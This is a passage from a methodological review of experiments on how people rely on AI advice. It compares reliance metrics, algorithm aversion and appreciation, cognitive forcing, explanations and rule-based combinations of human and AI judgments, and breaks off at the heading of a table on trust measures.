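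Switching and agreement don't account for whether the advice was right. Accuracy after disagreement does, but it can reward people for following the AI without thinking. In the example, the AI was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so someone who always followed it would score 75%, higher than the participant. Researchers can detect this strategy by reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together. A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse.

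Adding the two rates tests whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switched at random, say on 60% of disagreements, would have a relative AI reliance of about 60% and a relative self-reliance of about 40%. The sum is 100% whatever the rate of random switching. The participant in the example has a sum of 130% because they switched more often when the AI was right (70%) than when it was wrong (40%).

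The two figures for over-reliance differ because of the ten reviews on which the participant's initial decision and the AI's advice were both wrong. Including them gives 70%, the share of bad recommendations that end in a bad decision, while excluding them gives 40%, which measures how often the AI misled someone. The reason for excluding them is that the participant had already made those mistakes alone. But this assumes that the advice had no effect, when it may have stopped the participant from having second thoughts. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis instead divide by all initial disagreements, which gives 4/40, or 10%, for over-reliance and 9/40, or 22.5%, for under-reliance.

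Medical researchers call the four cases in which the participant gave up a correct answer "negative consultations". According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, Goddard and co-workers proposed in 2012 to measure automation bias by how often these occur.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort existing definitions into a traditional view, an appropriateness view and a dominance view. Each view can be applied to the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. The table also shows how many of the 100 reviews belong in each row.

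| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Reviews | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
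| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

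Researchers who take the traditional view compare only the advice and the final answer. Ten of the 22 studies did this. The method is simple and doesn't require a first answer, but in a yes-or-no task, counting cases of appropriate reliance adds little information beyond final accuracy. A participant who follows right advice or rejects wrong advice always ends up with the right answer, so the 77 cases of appropriate reliance in the example (50 + 6 + 21) are also the 77 correct final answers. The separate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are more informative because they show which kind of mistake the person makes.

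Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023. They argued that the traditional measures can't distinguish a person who recognised good advice from one who happened to have the same opinion. They therefore count only the cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first, and report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Ten studies took this view, but it has spread less widely than that number suggests, since Schemmer was an author of two of them and Gaole He, of Delft University of Technology, was an author of five.

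A weakness of the appropriateness view is that each participant's first answers affect which cases count. Relative self-reliance depends on the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. With an accurate AI there may be only a handful of these, and they will differ from person to person, so two participants with a relative self-reliance of 60% may have resisted very different errors. Training one group before the experiment will also change their first answers, and therefore the cases that count.

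Cabitza and co-workers proposed the dominance view, which only two studies used. They ask whether the AI moved the person toward its answer, and then whether this helped or did harm. They keep all eight combinations, including those in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Their term for the 21 reviews in which the participant was wrong at first and then followed correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance", which most other researchers would call appropriate reliance.

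Experiments on explanations show why a single score can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that include examples with other kinds. Relative AI reliance was higher with examples than with explanations based on features alone (by between 0.3% and 32.9%, with 99% confidence), but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation (by between 1.0% and 24.6%, with 95% confidence). Relative AI reliance alone would have made the examples look like an improvement. The two comparisons use different reference groups and the ranges are wide, but examples probably made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

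*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not make participants measurably better at overruling wrong advice. Participants overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their overall appropriate reliance, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation based on a series of such experiments, suggests one cause is that explanations can give people the illusion that they understand a system, which leads them to over-rely on it.

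### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

The best-known disagreement in this field also stems from differences in measurement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, while *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. The two papers addressed different questions, although later researchers often cite them as opposite answers to the same one.

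Dietvorst and co-workers asked participants to choose whether an algorithm's forecasts or a human's would determine their pay. Those who had watched the algorithm forecast, and so had seen it err, chose it less often, even when it had been more accurate than the human. Logg and co-workers used a two-stage procedure to measure the weight of advice. Their participants gave an estimate, saw advice and revised the estimate. They moved further toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from people.

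The same person can show both results. Suppose someone moves 30% of the way toward advice from people and 40% of the way toward the same advice from an algorithm. This is appreciation because the algorithm has more influence, but the person still gives more weight to their own opinion than to either source. If the algorithm then makes an obvious mistake and the person has to commit to either its forecasts or their own, they may well choose their own. The experiments differ in the alternative to the algorithm (other people's advice or a human forecaster, who may be the participant), in whether participants had seen the algorithm fail, and in whether they could compromise between the two.

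Researchers now use the terms more broadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, describes algorithm aversion as rejecting algorithms in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence for relying on them. It treats automation bias as the opposite, relying on AI more than its reliability justifies. The participant who judged the hotel reviews rejected correct advice in 9 of 30 disagreements and accepted wrong advice in 4 of 10. One researcher could report the first result as aversion and another could report the second as automation bias, but neither result alone establishes a general attitude to AI.

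*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Logg and co-workers and other researchers found less algorithm appreciation among professional forecasters than among laypeople, and that this made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. A general claim that people appreciate or avoid algorithms would therefore need to specify which people, and what they had seen the algorithm do.

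### Advice from several AIs

Until recently, nearly all these experiments had one AI that always gave advice. Two experiments from 2026 changed this while keeping the two-stage procedure.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested what happens when people consult several AIs. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. In the main study, 260 participants saw advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that follows a series of branching questions, and each was right in exactly 70% of the cases. A language model turned the tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Participants also had to identify the features the explanation mentioned, which ensured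 they read the advice but made the experiment unlike most real consultations.

The participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. Their final answers were right more often with three AIs than with one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of about 68% against 64%). In the recidivism task, the number of AIs made no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. Part of the gain from three AIs may have come from more accurate advice, since the majority of three imperfect models can be right more often than any one of them. Participants who followed the majority would then improve without getting any better at judging when to rely on advice.

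The reliance rates hardly changed with the number of AIs, except that agreement in the recidivism task rose from 80% with one AI to 85% with five, while switching did not change significantly. Tsuchiya and Baba reasonably concluded that reliance had not increased.

Whether the AIs agreed among themselves had a much larger effect. These are the results with three AIs, where reliance means following the majority:

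| Task | Relative AI reliance, unanimous | Relative AI reliance, split | Relative self-reliance, unanimous | Relative self-reliance, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Recidivism | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

In every task, people followed a unanimous panel more, whether it was right or wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba describe this as pressure to conform, which leads to over-reliance, and some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. But agreement among several models is also evidence. If unanimous panels are right more often, a sensible person will follow them more and will sometimes be misled, so a fall in relative self-reliance doesn't show that people decided badly. The researchers also did not assign agreement at random. It depended on the cases, some of which are easier than others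 for both people and models.

The two rates add up to 1.11, 0.96 and 0.91 for unanimous panels, and to 1.06, 1.06 and 1.02 for split panels. These sums are all close to 1, the value expected if people switch without regard to whether the advice is right. Participants responded to how many AIs agreed, but the sums suggest that within each level of agreement they had little ability to tell good advice from bad.

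The figures for relative self-reliance are also less precise than they look. In the recidivism task, the mean score against a unanimous panel is 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.51. Scores between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if almost everyone scored exactly 0 or 1, so the mean is far from almost every participant's score, as it is for the weight of advice. The scores are presumably this extreme because each participant had very few cases in which they were right and all three AIs were wrong.

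### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Developers can also design an AI to abstain, or withhold advice that is likely to be wrong or unhelpful. Wolczynski and colleagues studied how abstaining affects the advice that people do receive. They preregistered their hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting data. They recruited 600 people and analysed data from the 455 who passed their checks.

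Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were equally good. In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, the researchers told participants that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions between the third and the sixth. The researchers picked those two at random so that they could study the experience of seeing an AI abstain, separately from any benefit of withholding bad advice.

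The experiment measured acceptance on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice. The AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, so accepting the advice meant switching to that option.

Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with the AI that abstained. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, respectively. The effect of abstention differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount, but the decline among the less confident was not significant by itself. Wolczynski and colleagues found no such pattern when they used participants' actual accuracy instead of their self-ratings.

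Abstention seems to have prevented a decline among the self-rated experts more than it raised their acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early in the experiment and 41.4% later. In the abstention group, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because reconciling every recommendation with one's own opinion is tiring. The self-rated experts in the abstention group did report less effort when asked after the decisions. But the researchers estimate that lower effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

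Because all the advice was correct, the experiment can't measure over-reliance. An AI that keeps experts receptive to good recommendations may keep them equally receptive to bad ones. The person and the AI can also disagree when both are right, a case the eight combinations above don't cover. A participant who refuses to exchange one good credit card for another has made no mistake, but the main acceptance rate counts this the same as refusing to correct an error. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore analysed the two situations separately. Among self-rated experts, the estimated effect of abstention was larger when the first answer was wrong, though neither estimate was significant at the usual level.

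### Whether giving a first answer changes the result

All these measures rest on the assumption that people use advice in much the same way whether or not they have just given an answer, but this may not be true. People who have already answered may want to be consistent, or may not want to reopen a finished task. Those who see the advice immediately may take it as their starting point and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

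*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. Eight of them did this before they saw the AI's assessment and could then revise their answers. The other 11 saw the X-ray and the assessment together. The ground truth came from 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier. A finding counted as present if at least half of them had reported it.

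The final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-stage group and 89% in the two-stage group. This small gap is hard to interpret because most findings were absent. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, and every answer on the form was "no" by default. A radiologist who left the form unchanged would have agreed with the AI on 89% of findings and been 93% accurate, which is better than either group.

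The flagged findings are more informative. Radiologists reported 71% of them in the one-stage group and 65% in the two-stage group. The AI flagged a finding only when its confidence reached 60%, so Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just below and just above this threshold. These should be similar apart from the flag, so a sudden jump in how often radiologists report them suggests that the flag influenced the radiologists. The share reported rose across the threshold from 20% to 48% in the one-stage group and from 25% to 40% in the two-stage group.

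Seeing the advice first helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. For the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree, the results were:

| | One-stage accuracy | Two-stage accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

These effects almost cancelled out. Across all findings, the one-stage group was 91% accurate, the two-stage group 90%, and the AI alone 94%. Judged by accuracy alone, the order of events would have seemed to make no difference.

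The order mattered less for findings that need immediate medical care. Radiologists in the one-stage group reported 67% of those the AI flagged, compared with 65% in the two-stage group. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues decided on this comparison after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive. The experiment was also small, and they used a significance threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The difference between the groups in reporting flagged findings only narrowly met that threshold.

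The eight radiologists in the two-stage group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, participants with a single AI switched in 33% to 54% of disagreements, depending on the task. Expertise may explain part of the gap, but the procedures also differed. The Japanese participants made one judgment at a time and had to show that they had read the advice, while the radiologists had to go back over a form with 33 findings that they had just completed. Researchers who compare switching rates across two-stage experiments therefore need to check how much effort it took to reconsider an answer.

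Earlier comparisons of the two orders, summarised by Fogliato and colleagues, used laypeople and had mixed results. Green and Chen found that asking for a first prediction slightly improved performance. Another experiment by Fogliato and colleagues found neither anchoring nor a difference in performance. Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often when they had answered first. In the calorie experiments, which used human advisors, students who knew the food did about equally well with and without a first estimate, which suggests that making one has at most a small effect on accuracy.

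The evidence is thin, but where researchers found an effect on reliance, people followed the AI less when they had answered first. A two-stage experiment may therefore understate over-reliance, and overstate under-reliance, in workplaces where the advice arrives with the case. This matters less when comparing two kinds of explanation, because all participants answer first. It matters a great deal when testing remedies that work by making people think before they see the advice. Buçinca and co-workers tested the two-stage procedure itself as one of these remedies. Testing another one in a two-stage experiment gives the control group part of the treatment, so researchers may wrongly conclude that the remedy doesn't work.

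## One-stage experiments with separate comparison groups

Researchers can get a baseline without asking anyone for a first answer by randomly assigning some participants to decide alone and others to see the AI advice along with the case. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled, so a difference in their results is probably due to the advice. Often another group receives the same advice with an added feature, such as an explanation.

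The one-stage design is closer to workplaces where a loan officer opens an application and finds the AI's score already on the screen. It lets participants anchor on the AI's advice, which a two-stage experiment largely prevents.

The drawback is that researchers never learn what the same person would have decided without the advice. Suppose one group judges 65% of loan applications correctly alone and another judges 75% correctly with the AI. The advice may have corrected 10% of the decisions and made none worse, or corrected 25% and made 15% wrong. The averages are the same in both cases, but in the second, people need help to spot the AI's errors. Researchers can recover some of the missing information by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice, though they still can't tell which participants changed their minds. Like any between-subjects experiment, this design also needs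 more participants than one that tests each person both with and without the advice.

### Matching the accuracy of people and AI

By 2020, several experiments had reported that people decided better when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) listed eight such results, and in every case the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than people are alone, even an explanation that only persuades them to follow its advice will raise their accuracy.

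Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In pilot studies, unaided people were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The AI, a language model trained for each task, was right on 84%, 84% and 65%. The experiment had 1,626 participants, with about 100 in each condition.

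One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that supported the AI's answer or the words that supported each possible answer. An "adaptive" version highlighted words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote the explanations as short arguments based on a preparation book.

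People with the AI outperformed both the unaided group and the AI alone in all three tasks, a result called synergy. On the beer reviews, the group that saw only the AI's answer and confidence score was 89% accurate, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for the unaided group. None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over showing the confidence score. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer, for example, gave 88% on the beer reviews. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT, this kind of explanation raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

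The matched accuracy affected both findings. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same explanations might have looked useful, and synergy would have been harder to achieve.

The confidence score also gave participants much of the help that explanations might have given. Bansal and colleagues had corrected the model's scores to make them more reliable, and seven of its eight errors fell among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so a participant who read those reviews carefully would have checked nearly every error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations add little to a reliable confidence score, but weaker evidence about explanations shown without one.

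Pay and feedback probably mattered too. Workers earned five cents for each review they judged correctly, plus 50 cents if they exceeded 90% accuracy or a dollar if they exceeded 95%. Someone who copied the AI would have scored 84% and missed both bonuses. In the LSAT task, the bonus thresholds were 30% and 50%, so someone who copied the AI would have earned an extra two dollars. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right. One who judged book reviews wrote that they stopped taking the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers.

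On the book reviews, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, the opposite of what happened in the other two tasks. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes about books and learned to discount its advice. But they also say that the AI's errors overlapped more with people's errors on books than in the other tasks, which would make the mistakes harder to see.

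The researchers classified 409 responses in which participants described how they worked, and 25% of these described making a decision first and then checking it against the AI. This was more common in the LSAT task, where the advice appeared in a separate panel. In a one-stage experiment, researchers can control when the advice appears but not when people look at it, so some participants will turn the procedure into a two-stage one.

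### Making people think before they accept the advice

If people accept explanations without examining them, a better explanation may not help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to change how people used the explanations they already had. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression and prompt more careful thought.

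The analysis included 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each time from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and proposed replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates.

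Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. Three forcing procedures required participants to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give an answer first and then revise it. The last is the two-stage design. Each participant went through two conditions, with 12 scored meals in each, so the groups overlapped.

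| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong ingredient as the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy from 8% to 27%, but unaided people were right on 49% of the same meals. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by showing people the advice. Without the unaided group, readers couldn't tell how partial this recovery was. Forcing also didn't improve accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that it lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right, which offset the gain on the others.

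Buçinca and colleagues found a reduction in over-reliance for the three procedures as a group. They found no significant differences among the procedures, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than a 30-second wait. The reduction was significant only for the choice of ingredient. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, agreement with wrong advice fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

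Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice, but the two did not differ significantly in average trust (3.72 against 3.91 on a five-point scale) or willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78). The main support is that participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation could come from differences between people as easily as from differences between designs.

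The researchers also used a short questionnaire on how much people enjoy effortful thinking to check who benefited. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct complete decisions from 2% to 11% among high scorers. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. But both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers), so the apparent inequality depends on the measure used.

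### The effort of checking and the reward for being right

Most participants in the meal experiment had little reason to check the AI, because they received a flat $2.50 and only the best performer in each of three batches earned a $3 bonus. Over-reliance may then be a sensible way to save effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of a right answer. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Many earlier explanations did not do this. For instance, reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

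The researchers chose mazes because they could vary the effort the task required. Participants decided which of four exits the path from the start led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The researchers used four exits because someone who guesses at random will match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, while in a yes-or-no task the figure would be 50%, which would hide much of any difference in reliance.

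The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the explanation made no difference to over-reliance. In medium mazes (25 by 25), estimated over-reliance was lower with the explanation, but the data were also compatible with no effect. In large mazes (50 by 50), the explanation clearly reduced over-reliance and also raised accuracy. The estimates for medium and large mazes overlap considerably, so the study provides stronger evidence that the explanation helped in large mazes than that it helped more as the mazes became harder.

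Three further studies varied the explanation and the reward:

- Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more over-reliance than the highlighted path, and to about as much as no explanation. The 170 people who read the directions joined after the first study, whose participants served as the comparison, so the researchers had not assigned everyone at random at the same time.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each met about three wrong suggestions.
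- In a study of 114 people, each person solved some large mazes for one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. Over-reliance was lower at the higher rate. The highlighted path reduced it again, even with the bonuses.

In a fifth study, with 76 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money an explanation was worth to participants. Participants valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

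These studies help to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. A short beer review takes little time to read, so highlighted words save little effort. The highlights also don't reveal whether the AI is wrong, because a review can contain several enthusiastic words and still be negative. In a maze, a path through a wall proves that the AI made an error. Most real systems can't provide explanations that are this easy to check. A list of the features behind a loan decision contains nothing that shows an error as plainly, and the loan officer can't trace the decision to its end to see whether the borrower repays. The maze studies show that people will use an explanation that lets them verify the answer with little effort, but they don't establish how many real tasks allow such an explanation.

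None of these studies had an unaided group in the main phase, although participants solved a few mazes alone during training. The studies can therefore show whether advice with an explanation improved on advice without one, but not how much the advice itself helped or harmed.

### Agreement as a reason to follow

The AIs in these experiments were simulations or models trained for one task, but in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* the advice came from GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model. The 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, judged whether the asking price of a car was reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and the AI's overall advice. Half of them also saw two separate assessments, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the details. In each half, only some participants received explanations, which GPT-5.1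 also wrote.

Each participant judged 16 cars, for which three car experts had established the ground truth. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, both when the two assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right. This avoids a problem in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment with panels of AIs, where unanimity may have been a good reason to follow the advice.

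| | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: overruled wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: overruled wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people saw two assessments agree, they followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree had no effect. The researchers had instead expected disagreement to make people look harder. Participants received no feedback that could have taught them that agreement was uninformative in this experiment. The photograph and detail assessments also came from the same model and could share the same mistakes, so displaying both may reassure users more than is warranted.

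Explanations produced a small gain in this experiment, but no measurable improvement at overruling wrong advice. The gain is statistically fragile because it passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test but would have been borderline on a two-sided test. The four groups were right on between 61.8% and 66.9% of the cars, so all of them would have done better by copying the AI. There was no unaided group, so it is unknown whether the advice improved their judgment.

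The maze studies offer a likely reason why the explanations did not help people catch errors. The explanations described how the AI had assessed the car, but gave participants no new evidence about it and no quick way to test the answer. A language model can produce fluent reasons for any case, so explanations take much less effort to supply than they did in 2020, but nothing in these results suggests that fluency makes them easier to check.

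### Estimating reliance without first answers

Researchers can also use an unaided group to correct the agreement rate in each case for people who would have given the AI's answer anyway. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) used this method to estimate reliance from four existing datasets that had no first answers, including the beer and book reviews.

Suppose that the AI labels a hotel review as fake. Among unaided participants, 60% also call it fake, and among those who see the advice, 80% do. The other 40% of the unaided group represent the people whom the advice could have changed, and the advice moved agreement by 20 points. If *u* is the unaided group's rate of choosing the AI's answer and *a* is the aided group's rate, then

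estimated adoption = (*a* − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

which here is 0.20 / 0.40, or 50%. Berger and colleagues averaged these estimates over the cases in which the AI was right and, separately, over those in which it was wrong. In a yes-or-no task, the first average estimates relative AI reliance for the group, and 100% minus the second estimates relative self-reliance.

The calculation assumes that the two groups are alike, so that without advice the aided participants would have answered each case as the unaided ones did. Random assignment makes this assumption reasonable if both groups see the same cases under the same conditions and similar people drop out of each.

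The advice must also push people in only one direction. If three people in ten adopt the AI's answer and one in ten abandons it out of distrust, the formula gives a net movement of two in ten, which underestimates how many adopted it. The advice must not change how people examine the case either. The formula counts people as adopting the AI's answer even if they reached it through their own judgment, for example after reading a review more carefully because the AI flagged a phrase. It counts people who stopped reading and used no judgment of their own in the same way.

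Each case needs enough participants as well. In the fake hotel review data from Lai and Tan's experiment, only five people judged each review in each condition. If the advice had no effect and 60% of people would agree with the AI either way, two of the five unaided people and four of the five aided people might still agree by chance, giving an estimated adoption of 67%. The opposite result is equally likely and would give −200%, but Berger and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, so the two results average 33% even though the advice had no effect. They also set the estimate to zero when every unaided participant already agreed with the AI, which pulls the average down, so the net error is hard to predict. The beer and book reviews, with about 90 people in each condition, should give much steadier estimates.

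Even with perfect data, the method describes a group and, like an average weight of advice, can hide large differences between its members.

### Independent judgments combined by a rule

Berger and colleagues wanted these estimates so they could compare people who receive AI advice with a fixed rule that combines separate human and AI judgments. An organisation could use such a rule instead of showing people the advice. The rule could be a simple average, which Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel used to combine calorie estimates. Most studies of AI advice leave out this comparison and compare people who receive advice only with people alone and the AI alone.

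The hybrid confirmation tree is a decision rule in which a person and the AI first judge a case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. When there are only two possible answers, this is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI.

Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and that their errors are independent. The tree is right in three situations:

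- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 9.8%.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 16.8%.

The total is 82.6%, slightly better than the AI alone. With ordinary advice, the result depends on what the person does after a disagreement. Across their data, Berger and colleagues estimated that people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, the same person, advised by the same AI, would be right only 75.4% of the time.

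The researchers tested the tree on ten existing data sets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people about skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, rearrest and other subjects. They calculated its results by pairing unaided participants in every possible way, without anyone actually using the tree. It was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. In four sets, the range of plausible values for the difference included zero, so the advantage is clearer overall than in individual sets.

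The comparison with explained advice is less convincing than the headline result. By the researchers' criterion, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 conditions with explanations, but the range excluded zero in only four of those 11. In three of the four, participants had seen the explanation without the AI's answer, which the tree had used. The tree did worse than explained advice in three conditions, all from the hotel-review data, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and were poor tie-breakers.

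Berger and colleagues say the tree did better because people struggle to tell right advice from wrong and are reluctant to follow it. Judging by their figures, the reluctance seems to matter more. In disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong. These rates add up to 118%, compared with 114% for people with advice, so the second person was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The second person agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with advice. An organisation that fears rare AI errors more than common human ones might reasonably prefer giving people advice to using the tree.

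The 47% also shows that the errors weren't independent, since people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. If the second person in the example above has accuracies of 71% and 47%, instead of 70% both times, the tree's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 79.6%, just below that of the AI alone. The tree may therefore do better than ordinary advice without achieving synergy.

It also needs more labour. A second person had to decide 20% to 49% of the cases, depending on the dataset, while the people with advice worked alone. Part of the gain could come from the extra opinion, and might also appear if two people with advice could consult each other. The choice of tie-breaker matters too. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people of middling skill gained 9.7 points over ordinary advice when one of the best performers broke the ties, and lost 3.3 points when one of the worst did.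 A hospital could reserve its senior doctors for the disagreements, but those doctors would know that every case they received was disputed, whereas the people in these datasets did not know this.

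## Questionnaires and tasks that stand in for real decisions

The experiments described so far evaluate an AI by the decisions people make with it. Decisions don't show whether people understood the AI, found it tiring to use or thought it fair, so most researchers also ask participants about these things. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included ratings by participants, most commonly of confidence in their own decisions. Some researchers replace decisions with ratings or with a task that is easier to run, such as having participants predict the AI's answer. These substitutes save time and money, but a system that does well on them may not help people decide.

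### What participants rate

Besides confidence, trust and fairness, participants may rate how well they understand the AI's reasons, how much mental effort the task took and how satisfied they are with the system. They usually answer on a scale, such as from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

Some of these ratings concern facts that researchers can check, and participants often get them wrong. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives several examples from earlier work. Green and Chen found that participants who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when truthful ones revealed the bias. Ratings of fairness or effort are different because researchers often want the participant's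 impression itself.

### Five ways to measure trust

Researchers have measured trust in at least five ways, and each can give a high score for a reason other than trust.

| Measure | Example from a lending experiment | Another reason for a high score |
|---|---|---|
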